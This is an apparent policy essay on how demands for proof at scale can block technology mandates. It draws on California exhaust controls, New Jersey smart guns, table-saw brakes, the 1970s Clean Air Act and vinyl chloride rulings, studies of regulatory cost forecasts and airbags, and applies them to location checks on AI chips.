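Arrow and Fisher's argument for keeping options open assumes that waiting brings information. An example with invented numbers shows how much this assumption matters. A mandate costs firms 100, which they cannot recover. It has an even chance of yielding benefits of 50 a year until the technology becomes obsolete five years from now, and otherwise yields nothing. Ignoring interest, acting now is worth 0.5 × 250 − 100 = 25.

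Now suppose the legislature can first run a one-year trial that costs 5 and shows whether the technology works. If it works, the legislature imposes the mandate with four years left and gains 200 − 100 = 100. If it doesn't, the legislature drops the idea and saves the 100. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45, which is better than acting now.

But the trial may produce no usable evidence, perhaps because manufacturers won't take part. Let *q* be the chance that it does, and suppose the legislature won't act without evidence. Waiting is then worth 50*q* − 5, so acting now is better whenever *q* is below 0.6. At *q* = 0.3, waiting is worth only 10. In the full loop *q* is zero, and the legislature gives up a mandate worth 25 and also pays for the trial.

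In this example, the legislature would gain nothing by changing its mind after a wasted year. With four years left, a mandate with an even chance of working has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 − 100 = 0.

A small compulsory trial could avoid the problem. Suppose the legislature first applies the mandate to a tenth of the product for a year, at a cost of 10, and learns whether the technology works. If it does, the legislature extends the mandate to the rest at a further cost of 90. Even if the small mandate brought no benefit in its first year, this plan would be worth 0.5 × (200 − 100) − 0.5 × 10 = 45, the same as a voluntary trial certain to produce evidence. The assumption of no early benefit suits chips because smugglers could buy the ones without checks.

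### Why a firm might withhold evidence

A manufacturer's decisions partly determine *q*. Let *r* be the rise in the chance of a mandate if the manufacturer deploys the feature successfully, *K* its cost of complying with the mandate, and *g* its commercial gain from deploying. The manufacturer is better off withholding the evidence when *r* × *K* exceeds *g*.

Suppose complying with a mandate would cost a firm $200 million, and a successful deployment would raise the chance of that mandate from 30% to 60%. Deploying then adds $60 million to the firm's expected compliance costs. If the firm would earn only $40 million from the deployment, it is better off not deploying, although it would have gone ahead if the deployment did not affect the chance of a mandate.

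The more weight legislators give to deployment evidence, the larger *r* becomes, so a strict demand for evidence can make that evidence less likely to appear. The effect is greatest under a conditional mandate, which applies only once a stated condition is met. If one successful product automatically triggers the law, *r* is close to 1. A company that sells the feature to manufacturers has the opposite incentive, because a mandate would bring it customers.

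Economists have modelled a similar problem in which firms hold back research. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, considered a regulator that sets a demanding standard but cannot commit to keeping it. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, summarises Yao's result that an industry that decides jointly how much to invest will invest too little if the regulator does not fully know what the industry could invent.

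In Puller's model, the regulator announces a standard, firms do research to make compliance cheaper, the regulator sees the results and revises the standard, and the firms then compete for customers. Research that makes compliance cheaper gives the regulator a reason to tighten the standard, which raises firms' costs again. Puller calls this the ratchet effect.

Competition gives firms a reason to do the research anyway. A firm that can comply more cheaply than its rivals may gain from a tighter standard, because their costs rise more than its own. Puller cites the appliance maker Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter energy rules.

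In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist does no research if the regulator is free to revise the standard. Regulation then achieves 83% of the possible gain in welfare, compared with 98% if the regulator commits to a standard. With two competing firms the figures are 99% and 100%, so the lack of commitment hardly matters. But the advantage of competition disappears if firms can easily copy each other, because neither does any research when at least 80% of the benefit would spill over to the other.

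Puller warns that the results are sensitive to the assumptions and that it is hard to match them to a real industry. The model also leaves out uncertainty, but a dispute over evidence is about uncertain performance. It still suggests that market structure matters. Nvidia's dominance puts AI chips closer to the monopoly case, though a smaller competitor such as AMD might gain from a mandate that it could meet more cheaply than Nvidia.

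### Exhaust devices in California

California passed a conditional mandate in 1960 to reduce smog from car exhaust. The California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board's *Report to Governor Edmund G. Brown and the Legislature* (1961) explains that new cars throughout the state would need exhaust controls within one year of the board certifying at least two devices. The board had to consider cost and durability as well as emissions, and it could exempt types of car for which no device was available.

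Four partnerships from outside the car industry applied for certification in 1961. They spent about $20 million on development, according to TIME's *Autos*. Three of their systems used catalytic converters, and the fourth burned off pollutants with a flame. The board approved all four on 17 June 1964.

The carmakers had said they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. On 12 August 1964, eight weeks after the approvals, the four largest told the board they would meet the requirement on most 1966 models. The dates come from a selection of state records that the carmakers' lawyers filed with the US Supreme Court in General Motors' *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971).

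The same records show that Chrysler applied for approval of its own system in July 1963, eleven months before the board certified the independent devices. Ford, General Motors and American Motors did not apply until September and October 1964. The threat of having to buy from outsiders therefore explains the timing of those three companies' applications much better than the timing of Chrysler's.

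The board did not wait for proof at scale. Its staff reported that the flame device lacked adequate durability data beyond 12,000 miles and that its cost to car owners was still uncertain, but they recommended certification on condition that the makers sent monthly progress reports. They also warned that the device would deliver the claimed reductions only if owners had it serviced every year.

That condition soon became a problem because a 1965 state law excluded compulsory maintenance, and the board doubted that the systems would still meet the limits after a year of normal driving. In September the board made the certificates of four systems that were not in production valid only if the state required regular servicing. It also limited a fifth system, already in production, to 1966 models.

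By then the carmakers were fitting their own systems, most of which pumped air into the exhaust. The board also exempted about 2% of 1966 vehicles because no practical control existed for them. California had required controls without waiting for them to be proven at scale, but the independent makers who had supplied the evidence lost the new-car market.

Their experience may have discouraged further investment. At a state hearing in March 1966, Louis Fuller, Los Angeles County's air pollution control officer, said his impression was that one maker, Norris Thermador, wanted some assurance before spending millions of dollars to produce a possible device for used cars. He thought the company was worried about what the legislature might do next, and about the rule that the mandate needed two approved devices. Under that rule, a company could succeed with its own device and still have no market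 until a competitor did too. A $65 price limit was another obstacle.

California later addressed the two-device problem for some used-car controls. Provisions in the California Code let the state require the first manufacturer to share its patents until the state had certified a second device. That would protect buyers from a monopoly but also reduce the reward for being first.

### The 1969 antitrust suit

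In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four carmakers and their trade association. TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the department accused them of hindering and delaying pollution controls as far back as 1953. The department alleged that executives had lied when they called exhaust controls on all 1966 models "technologically impossible", and had changed their position only because outside companies had developed similar devices.

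The department also said that the carmakers had agreed to delay a simpler device by a year. The device cost consumers $5 to $10 and fed unburned petrol from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, back into the engine. The department accused the companies of using a patent-sharing agreement to limit what they would pay outsiders for pollution-control inventions. The companies denied wrongdoing.

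No court decided whether the main allegations were true. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months without issuing an indictment, and the parties then settled. Judge Curtis, who approved the settlement, noted that the government was relying on "a novel and unadjudicated theory" (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, 1970). The carmakers refused to admit liability. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (1973), the plaintiffs in related private lawsuits conceded that their case was not about proving any specific delay or a conspiracy against outside device makers.

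The settlement did address the behaviour that would have kept evidence from regulators. It prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

If the allegations were true, Puller's model helps explain why such an agreement would work. Companies that act together no longer have a competitive reason to be ready first. If they also share their patents freely, a company that does the research gains no advantage over the others. A trade association can have a similar effect without an illegal agreement, because its public position may hide differences between members.

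### Smart guns in New Jersey

New Jersey tried a conditional mandate for personalised handguns, often called smart guns, which are designed to fire only for an authorised user. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130* (2002), the process of imposing the mandate would begin when the state's attorney general reported that such guns were available for retail sale. The gun could not be a prototype and had to come from a regular manufacturing process that produced multiple copies, but the dealer who received it could be in any state.

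The state police would publish a list of approved models about two years after the attorney general's report. About three years after the first smart gun went on sale in the United States, New Jersey dealers would be allowed to sell only smart handguns, except to police. A gun shop in Maryland could therefore start the process that would end ordinary handgun sales in New Jersey.

In 2014 the German company Armatix tried to sell its iP1 pistol in the United States. The gun fired only when close to a special wristwatch. A California shop that had displayed the pistol faced calls for a boycott and distanced itself from the product. A Maryland shop owner dropped his plan to sell it after receiving death threats.

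The attorney general then decided that the iP1 did not meet the law's definition, because anybody could fire it while the watch was in range. NRA-ILA (2023), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, cites this as part of the law's "abject failure". The decision also meant that the dealers' opponents had fought a sale that would not have triggered the mandate.

Supporters of the law came to see the trigger as a mistake. In 2014, Loretta Weinberg, the majority leader of the state senate, offered to introduce a repeal if the NRA would stop obstructing smart guns. According to The Truth About Guns, a gun-rights blog, state Democrats later argued that the law had held back development because gun-rights advocates did not want to start the three-year clock.

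Smart guns also faced obstacles besides the law. Gun owners had already boycotted Smith & Wesson in 2000 after its agreement with the federal government, which included developing smart guns. Many buyers also doubted that the electronics would work in an emergency. A New Jersey law whose mandate was not triggered automatically might have provoked less opposition, but it would not have created demand for smart guns.

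New Jersey never put the 2002 requirement into effect in the sixteen years it was law, according to *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, a summary by the gun-control group Giffords. The New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019) replaced it with a commission to set performance standards and approve models. Retailers would have to offer an approved smart gun but could still sell ordinary handguns, so bringing a smart gun to market would no longer lead to a ban on other handguns.

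### Who can supply the proof, and who can block it

California's condition was easier to meet because a state board judged the evidence before anyone sold the product. An outside company needed a device, test cars and money. A carmaker could refuse to buy the device but could not stop the board from certifying it.

New Jersey made the evidence depend on a commercial sale, which required a gunmaker willing to supply the product and a dealer willing to stock it. Opponents could therefore keep the evidence from being produced by pressuring a few shops. The attorney general's ruling on the iP1 also meant that even a product on sale might not count.

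The two laws also gave established manufacturers different incentives. Once California had certified the independent devices, a carmaker without its own system would have had to buy one from outside, so each company had a reason to finish its own. In New Jersey, gunmakers faced no deadline until somebody sold a qualifying product, so they could avoid the deadline by not selling one.

A chip law could follow California by making the requirement depend on independent certification. An outside company can test location checks on chips it buys, but it may need the manufacturer's help to change the chips' firmware. Congress could require manufacturers to give certified testers that access. Otherwise, a manufacturer that opposed the mandate could block the proof by refusing to help.

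### Table-saw brakes

Table saws show what can happen when the evidence does become available. In 1999 Stephen Gass, an American inventor, developed a brake that detects when skin touches the spinning blade. Contact changes a small electrical signal that the saw sends through the blade, and a block of aluminium then springs into the teeth, stopping the blade within a few thousandths of a second. The user usually suffers a small cut instead of losing a finger.

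Gass and his partners offered the technology to established sawmakers, who did not adopt it. In 2003 they asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household products, to require this kind of protection. Their company, SawStop, began selling its own saws the following year. Schools and professional workshops bought them without being legally required to, so the brakes built up years of use in ordinary conditions.

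Puller mentions power tools as an industry in which some firms innovate and encourage regulation while others press for weaker standards. SawStop had a clear interest in a mandate because it held many of the patents. It could also create deployment evidence by building a complete saw and selling it directly, which the makers of exhaust devices could not do because they depended on carmakers to install their products.

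The commission proposed a mandatory standard in 2017 and a revised version in 2023, but it has never adopted one. By 2017 the brakes had been on sale for thirteen years. The commission estimated that blade contact was sending about 30,000 people a year to American emergency departments, and there was little doubt that the brakes could prevent many of these injuries.

Opponents still had arguments about cost and competition. The commission expected the price of the cheapest saws to more than double, and some buyers might keep an old saw or use a more dangerous tool instead. Manufacturers also feared dependence on SawStop's patents. Bosch had introduced a competing saw with its own safety system, but SawStop won a patent case in 2017 that blocked imports of the Bosch saw. SawStop later offered to give up an important patent if the commission adopted the rule.

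Some buyers wanted the brake, so the demand for deployment evidence was not self-defeating in this case. The evidence showed that the brake worked, but it was not enough to produce a mandate because it did not show that every buyer should have to pay for it. Legislators who ask for proof at scale should therefore say which objections it would settle.

### Ways out of the loop

Independent suppliers can provide evidence that established manufacturers would rather withhold. They need enough access to the product to test it, and enough chance of sales to justify the cost. Regulators also need to check these suppliers' claims, because the suppliers can profit from a favourable decision. Puller describes how the oil company Unocal told California's air regulator in 1991 that changing the composition of petrol could reduce emissions fairly cheaply. Unocal did not mention that it was seeking patents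 on such fuels. The state adopted standards that overlapped with the patents, and courts later allowed Unocal to charge infringing refiners 5.75 cents a gallon.

A government can pay for a trial itself. American agencies could test location checks in their own data centres and hire another team to imitate smugglers. Such a trial would not reproduce the conditions in every foreign data centre, but it could answer many of the associations' questions, and the government would not have to wait for the industry to volunteer. Manufacturers can also produce early evidence, as General Motors did with its airbag trial in the 1970s.

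Customers can produce deployment evidence before a feature is required if they find it useful enough to adopt voluntarily. Some data-centre operators want to know where their chips are for security or insurance reasons, and Nvidia's tracking software now lets them do so. Their experience could show how often a location check fails in normal use, but not how well it resists smugglers.

Another jurisdiction can also require a technology first. California's exhaust rule took effect before the first federal exhaust limits, which covered 1968 models, and Congress could draw on several years of the state's experience when it wrote the much stricter federal car standards of 1970. No US state could do the same for chip exports, which the federal government controls, but a country that imports chips could require checks in its own data centres.

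Congress could also change the incentives by guaranteeing a delay between a successful trial of a location check and a mandate. Heyes (1995), in *Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries*, modelled a regulator that can choose how long to wait before tightening an environmental standard, and found that the regulator can use the delay to influence the supply of new clean technology. A guaranteed delay for location checks would give companies time to benefit from taking part, which would reduce their reason to withhold evidence, but more chips could reach China in the meantime.

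A threat could instead encourage companies to supply evidence. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that a government may sometimes do best by making stricter regulation possible but not certain. Compulsory on-site audits could be the fallback if officials missed the deadline for a chip rule, and could also apply to chipmakers that supplied no trial data. Chipmakers would then lose by withholding evidence, as long as they expected good evidence to spare them the audits.

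### Recognising a self-defeating demand

A demand for deployment evidence is self-defeating if nobody can supply the evidence without the mandate, or if those who can supply it would lose by doing so. To find out whether this is the case, Congress could ask those making the demand to describe a trial they would accept, which the associations' letter did not do. If a government agency or an outside supplier could run that trial, someone could meet the demand. If meeting it would require installing the checks on most of the world's AI chips, Congress would have to decide without that evidence.

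Past behaviour can also help explain why the evidence is missing. If manufacturers had repeatedly declined outside offers to test the feature, or dealers had been threatened for selling it, that would suggest somebody had blocked the evidence. A company memo rejecting a profitable deployment because it might lead to a mandate would be more conclusive, since it would show that *r* × *K* outweighed *g* in practice.

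Low sales alone would not prove that a demand for deployment evidence is self-defeating, because customers may dislike the product or it may work badly. Investigators would need to compare places where deployment could trigger a mandate with similar places where it could not. New Jersey's law made that comparison difficult because a sale in any state could trigger the mandate, so gunmakers could not sell anywhere in the country without that risk.

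Steady voluntary deployment would be evidence against a self-defeating loop, especially if the manufacturer published the failures as well as the successes. So would an offer from the trade associations to support a mandate if a specified trial succeeded. Their July 2025 letter contained no such offer, but Congress could still ask for one. If the associations named a standard that an independent trial could meet, the dispute would be about test results. Congress would have good reason to stop waiting if they kept raising the standard after each successful trial.

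## Claims that a standard could not be met, compared with what happened

The Semiconductor Industry Association called location checks "potentially infeasible", a prediction that Congress cannot fully test before voting. "Infeasible" could mean that nobody can build the technology, that companies cannot finish it by the deadline, or that it would cost too much. In the early 1970s, American carmakers and plastics manufacturers made similar predictions about federal limits, and those predictions can now be checked against what happened.

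### The car limits of 1970

Amendments to the Clean Air Act that became law on 31 December 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) by 90% in their 1975 models, and nitrogen oxides by 90% in their 1976 models. For 1975, the EPA set limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and a car had to stay within them for 50,000 miles. Lee Iacocca, a senior Ford executive, had warned that the bill could stop car production.

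The most promising technology was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system coated with a metal such as platinum. The metal speeds up reactions that turn hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide. No carmaker had yet mass-produced the converters.

Congress allowed the EPA to postpone the 1975 limits once, for a year, if four conditions held:

- the delay was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
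- the carmakers had made every good-faith effort to comply;
- the company applying had shown that effective technology would not be available in time;
- a study by the National Academy of Sciences, and any other information the EPA had, did not show that the technology was available.

Five companies applied in the spring of 1972. The federal appeals court in Washington set out the evidence in its 1973 ruling, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. Of the 500 test cars for which the EPA had results, only one had met both limits, and none had been driven 50,000 miles. The academy had reported in January 1972 that the necessary technology was "not available at this time", but it thought the larger carmakers might still succeed if they could replace worn converters, rely on nearly lead-free petrol and average their results across many cars.

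William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused the delay in May 1972. He said the companies had not proved that they would fail.

### From test cars to a forecast

The EPA estimated a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. A factor of 2 would mean that emissions doubled as the equipment aged. The academy had used 2.5. The EPA calculated an average factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, which meant that their hydrocarbon emissions would fall as they aged.

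The choice of factor could decide whether a car passed. If a car emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor would predict 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles, well within the limit. The academy's factor would predict 0.75 grams at the same mileage, nearly twice the limit.

General Motors had done little testing of the type of converter the EPA preferred. The agency therefore took emissions data from General Motors cars without converters and calculated what the emissions would be with converters tested mostly on Fords. Its forecast for the three largest carmakers was based on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

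### The burden of proof and the costlier mistake

In February 1973 the court sent the refusal back to the EPA but rejected the carmakers' argument that the agency could consider only technology that existed when they applied. Their engineers had admitted that they could keep improving a design during the two years it took to prepare for production. The EPA could therefore predict what technology would be available, but it had to show that its method was reliable.

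Judge Harold Leventhal divided the burden of proof between the two sides. The carmakers held the test data, so they had to produce evidence that they could not comply, and he found that they had done so. The EPA used its own calculations to outweigh those tests, so it had to justify the calculations. But it had left many assumptions unexplained and had not estimated its margin of error. Leventhal anticipated the reply that one working light bulb is enough to prove the principle, and wrote that the EPA did not yet have one.

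He also asked whether wrongly granting a one-year delay or wrongly refusing it would do more harm. The academy expected the delay to add little pollution, because 1974 cars already had to emit far less than uncontrolled ones. Wrongly refusing it could damage an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended. It could even increase pollution, if buyers disliked the new cars and kept their old ones.

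An EPA official, George Allen, had argued against a delay. He said the agency could relax the limits later if nobody could meet them, but it probably could not reverse an unnecessary delay. Leventhal replied that relaxing the limits late would hurt the company that had made the most progress. Ford appeared to be ahead of General Motors. If Ford retooled for strict limits and the EPA then relaxed them, its cars would perform worse than its rivals'.

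His reasoning can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the chance that the technology will not be ready, *E* the harm from an unnecessary delay and *C* the harm from mistakenly refusing a delay. Refusing is better only if (1 − *p*) × *E* is greater than *p* × *C*, or equivalently if *p* is below *E* / (*E* + *C*). If *C* were four times *E*, the agency should refuse only if *p* was below 20%. With chips, *E* could be much larger relative to *C*, because diversion is so hard to reverse.

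The court gave the EPA 60 days to reconsider the delay, rather than granting it, and suggested temporary limits stricter than those for 1974. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with sending the case back but did not think judges were competent to assess deterioration factors. He would have required the EPA to let the companies challenge its methods before it decided.

### Stricter limits in California

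In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay and set two sets of temporary limits for 1975 models. The national limits were 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, compared with the 1.6 and 19 grams Ford had proposed. The California limits were 0.9 and 9 grams, which he expected to require converters on most cars.

Californians bought roughly a tenth of the country's new cars. Manufacturers could therefore learn to mass-produce catalytic converters without putting them on every car they sold, and a serious defect would affect fewer drivers.

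Converters spread faster than this plan required. General Motors put them on nearly all its 1975 cars, partly because cleaning the exhaust after it left the engine let engineers tune the engine for better fuel economy. About 85% of new American cars had converters that year. The California limits made the government's requirement less risky, but they did not give the industry a year of experience with converters before national use.

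For the 1977 model year, Volvo sold a car in California with a newer three-way converter, which removes nitrogen oxides as well as hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and a sensor that helped control the mix of air and fuel. In certification tests, its emissions were below all three limits Congress had originally intended. Honda had already met the 1975 limits in EPA tests in late 1972, using a redesigned engine without a converter.

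These cars are strong evidence against the claim that the limits were technically impossible to meet. They are weaker evidence about timing, because one successful model does not show that a large manufacturer could have converted its whole range by 1975.

### Extensions, costs and defects

Congress delayed the limits again in 1974, during the energy crisis. The EPA added another year in March 1975 because it worried that converters would release harmful amounts of sulphuric acid, although later roadside tests found much less than it had feared. By the summer of 1977 carmakers were preparing 1978 models that would break the law, and in August Congress changed the timetable. Leventhal had predicted that the government would never use its power to shut the industry down.

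| Pollutant | Original limit, grams per mile | Original model year | Model year the limit applied nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some 1981 and 1982 models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Phased in from 1994 to 1996 |

The carmakers' warnings about timing therefore seem more accurate than their warnings that the standard could not be met at all. But the delays do not prove that the carmakers could not have met the first deadline, because they had much less reason to try once Congress had moved it.

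The Bureau of Labor Statistics valued the emission equipment added to 1975 models at a little over $100 a car. The 1981 limits added several hundred dollars more. A hot catalytic converter could set fire to dry grass under a parked car, and some converters smelled of rotten eggs. Some owners ruined theirs by filling up with cheaper leaded petrol.

Passing the official test did not guarantee low emissions on the road. The EPA ordered Chrysler to recall about 208,000 of its 1975 cars because badly adjusted carburettors were producing too much carbon monoxide. Leventhal had asked whether ordinary owners would maintain their cars as carefully as the companies maintained their test vehicles.

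### The vinyl chloride limit

Plastics manufacturers met a strict limit on vinyl chloride much faster. This gas is used to make polyvinyl chloride (PVC), the plastic in many pipes and floor coverings. In January 1974 the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a rare liver cancer. The industry had been allowing workers to breathe air containing up to 500 parts per million of vinyl chloride. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, lowered the limit to 50 in April. In October it set a permanent limit of 1 part per million, averaged over eight hours.

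According to the Second Circuit's *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), OSHA's own consultants, Foster D. Snell, doubted that engineering could bring the average vinyl chloride level below 2 to 5 parts per million in plants making the gas, or below 10 to 15 in plants making PVC. They expected the price of vinyl chloride to rise from 7.41 to 7.69 cents a pound at 2 to 5 parts per million, but to 12.71 cents at the lowest detectable level.

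Arthur D. Little, a consultancy working for the industry's trade association, gave a far worse forecast, estimating that 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and $65 billion to $90 billion of annual production were at risk. It assumed that PVC production would stop. Only about 6,500 people worked in the plants making vinyl chloride and PVC, so nearly all the threatened jobs were in other businesses that depended on the plastic.

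No plant had yet reached 1 part per million. OSHA conceded that some jobs would not meet the limit soon, but it expected that most jobs would eventually meet it most of the time. The court upheld the rule in January 1975, saying the manufacturers "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". It pointed out that the industry had also called the 50-part limit impossible and had then made large improvements within weeks. Goodrich had cut average exposure in several PVC plants from 35–40 parts per million to 12–13 within months.

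The rule required companies to reduce exposure through engineering as far as they could, and then to give workers respirators if the air still exceeded the limit. The court could therefore find the rule feasible without deciding whether every plant could reach 1 part per million through engineering alone. Even so, the Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* said the court had dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply.

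OSHA's vinyl chloride limit took effect in April 1975. Within a year of OSHA issuing the rule, a company was selling a process that stripped leftover vinyl chloride out of the plastic, which improved production and reduced workers' exposure. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) reports that direct costs were only 20–25% of the forecast. Most plants complied within about two years, and the predicted collapse did not happen. Union Carbide, already operating under the rule, later asked OSHA to remove "unnecessary and costly restrictions".

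OSHA's 1978 workplace lead limit shows why a low final cost can be misleading. Companies spent less than expected, largely because they relied on hygiene and protective equipment instead of cleaning the air. The new smelting methods OSHA had in mind made little progress, and the only American smelter using one of them went bankrupt. In 1994, some exposures were still above the limit.

### What the systematic studies found

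A few famous cases cannot show how often forecasts are wrong. In 1992 Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to examine OSHA's forecasts. Researchers compared forecasts with outcomes for eight health and safety standards, including the 1974 vinyl chloride standard (Office of Technology Assessment, *OSHA's 1974 vinyl chloride standard*, 1993). Harrington and colleagues later classified six of the comparisons and found that the forecasts had overestimated total cost in four, underestimated it in one and been about right in one.

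The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) found that OSHA gave too little attention to new technology and collected too little information about the results of its rules. OSHA had a legal reason to be cautious about new technology, since it had to convince judges that companies could comply, and estimates based on existing equipment were safer.

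Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson made a broader comparison in a 1999 working paper, covering 25 rules, mostly American environmental and workplace regulations. They searched published research and consulted more than 50 experts to find rules with both a government cost forecast and a detailed later estimate. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure was within the forecast's stated range of error or within 25% of a single estimate.

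| What the agency forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or other harm | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The published version of *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) expanded the sample to 28 rules. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. But for EPA and OSHA rules, forecasts of cost per unit were too low about as often as too high.

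Total cost can come in below the forecast because less gets done than expected. If an agency expects 100 factories to install filters costing $1 million each and only 50 do so, the total is half the forecast, even though the agency estimated the price of a filter correctly. Spending on OSHA's coke oven rule fell far below the forecast largely because many plants did not fully comply. A chip rule could also appear inexpensive if companies carried out few of the checks it required.

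Some requirements cost more than expected. The third brake light, which American cars must have at the centre rear, cost about twice the government's forecast. Harrington and colleagues left it out of their study because it was a road safety rule, but it is relevant here because a chip mandate would also require manufacturers to add a feature to a product. Repairs under the EPA's vehicle inspection programme cost slightly more than expected and reduced pollution much less than expected.

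Later reviews found more mixed results. In *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), the White House budget office compared the forecast and actual ratios of benefits to costs for 47 rules. The forecast was too optimistic for 22 rules, too pessimistic for 14 and about right for 11. Harrington's *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006) covered 61 rules and found 24 forecasts too optimistic, 21 too pessimistic and 16 about right. The Cato Institute reports that a later project by Resources for the Future found benefits overestimated in 10 of 22 cases and underestimated in six.

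Regulators can overestimate the costs of most rules and still be unbiased, according to *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011). Counting the errors is misleading if most rules cost a little less than forecast and a few cost much more. Suppose a regulator forecasts a cost of 100 for each of ten rules, and nine cost 80 while one costs 280. Nine of the ten forecasts are too high, but the forecasts are correct on average.

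### Why industry forecasts need their own record

These studies mainly test forecasts by government agencies, so they do not show how far to trust an industry's forecasts. In 1980 the consultancy Putnam, Hayes & Bartlett compared both kinds of forecast with actual capital spending on pollution control in several industries. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% below actual spending to 156% above it, and the industries' overestimates were somewhat larger. Harrington and colleagues warned that the spending data were too broad to support firm conclusions.

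Agencies get much of their cost data from the companies they regulate. Those companies are quick to complain when an estimate is too low, but few people have the same incentive to challenge one that is too high. A company may also overestimate in good faith if it quotes the price of equipment already on sale instead of paying engineers to find a cheaper way to comply with a rule that may never take effect.

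*Not Too Costly, After All* (2004) argues that agencies frequently overestimate costs, and its examples include vinyl chloride and acid rain. Early industry estimates for cutting sulphur dioxide under the acid rain programme ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits were selling for about $150 a ton by early 1999. In another case, officials expected a limit on a chemical in beef to require the destruction of at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers found ways to reduce the contamination and only three had to be destroyed. Advocates tend to cite the most dramatic mistakes, so these cases show that forecasts can be badly wrong but not how often they are.

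Delay can also make a correct cost forecast look wrong, because an industry may use the extra time to find a cheaper method. Chemical companies made rapid progress on substitutes for CFCs during the two years it took to develop the American rule. Harrington and colleagues point out that an immediate rule might have cost closer to the original estimate.

### What a fair base rate would need

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns rules that never took effect. Suppose industries call 100 proposed rules infeasible, and governments adopt 50 of them. If companies comply with 40 of the 50, the warnings appear to be wrong 80% of the time. But if 40 of the 50 abandoned rules were infeasible, half of the 100 warnings were right. Researchers can measure compliance with the adopted rules, but they have to estimate whether companies could have met the others.

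A fair study would therefore start with warnings made before anyone knew how the rules would turn out. It would include proposals that governments weakened, postponed or dropped, and it would record each industry's exact words, because "impossible" and "impossible by 1975" are different predictions. Claiming that no car can meet a limit is also different from claiming that a company cannot change every model in time.

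Researchers would then need independent measurements of performance in ordinary use and a record of every waiver and extension. They would also have to separate the industry's forecasts from the government's. The most useful comparisons for chips would be with other product features that somebody has a reason to defeat.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's March 2026 statement would be hard to include in such a study, because the phrase "potentially infeasible" specifies no method, date or cost. Congress could ask the association for all three before deciding how much weight to give the warning.

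## Airbags and train control: a mandate delayed for trials and a mandate passed before them

American regulators first proposed compulsory airbags in 1969, but Congress did not require them until 1991, after two decades of argument, partly about whether road trials had shown enough. Congress set a deadline for automatic train control after only small pilots, giving railways seven years to install the equipment, though they took twelve.

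### The first airbag rules

An airbag inflates when a sensor detects a crash and then deflates, all in less than half a second. Unlike a seat belt, it requires no action from the occupant. In the early 1970s only 20% to 30% of Americans used lap belts, and 1% to 5% used a lap belt with a shoulder harness.

In July 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring airbags by January 1972. It later accepted any "passive restraint", meaning a device that protects people without their doing anything, such as a seat belt that wraps around them when the door closes. It also kept moving the deadline, and by early 1972 new cars did not need full passive protection until August 1975.

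Most carmakers challenged the rule in court, arguing that the department could require only technology that was ready to install. Judge Peck (1972) rejected that argument in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, holding that regulators could make carmakers develop new technology but could not demand the impossible.

The court still blocked the rule because the official specification for crash-test dummies was too loose. It allowed a dummy's neck to be stiff or flexible, and its head and chest could also vary, so two careful laboratories could test identical cars and get different results. Peck concluded that the government could make companies invent a safety device but not the test for it. He ordered a better specification and a later deadline. Judge William Miller, who dissented on this point, thought the ruling would postpone a promising device indefinitely.

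Chipmakers could make the same argument against Huizenga's amendment, which sets no measurable standard for location checks. That is a better reason to object than the lack of a global trial.

### General Motors' small fleet

General Motors began selling cars with airbags for the 1974 model year and could build 100,000 a year. It sold 10,243 in three years, according to Albaum's *Safety Sells* (2005). Albaum had been an executive at a car insurer and a director of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which campaigned for airbags and supported this history. He acknowledges these ties.

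The oil crisis had hurt sales of the large cars that carried the airbags. Dealers also discouraged buyers, as a *Wall Street Journal* reporter found when he tried to order a car with airbags. In 1979 General Motors' president, Elliott Estes, admitted that the company "didn't really push" them. A later study for the government found no lack of commitment at General Motors and blamed the dealers and buyers' own doubts. The company said it lost $250 on each system.

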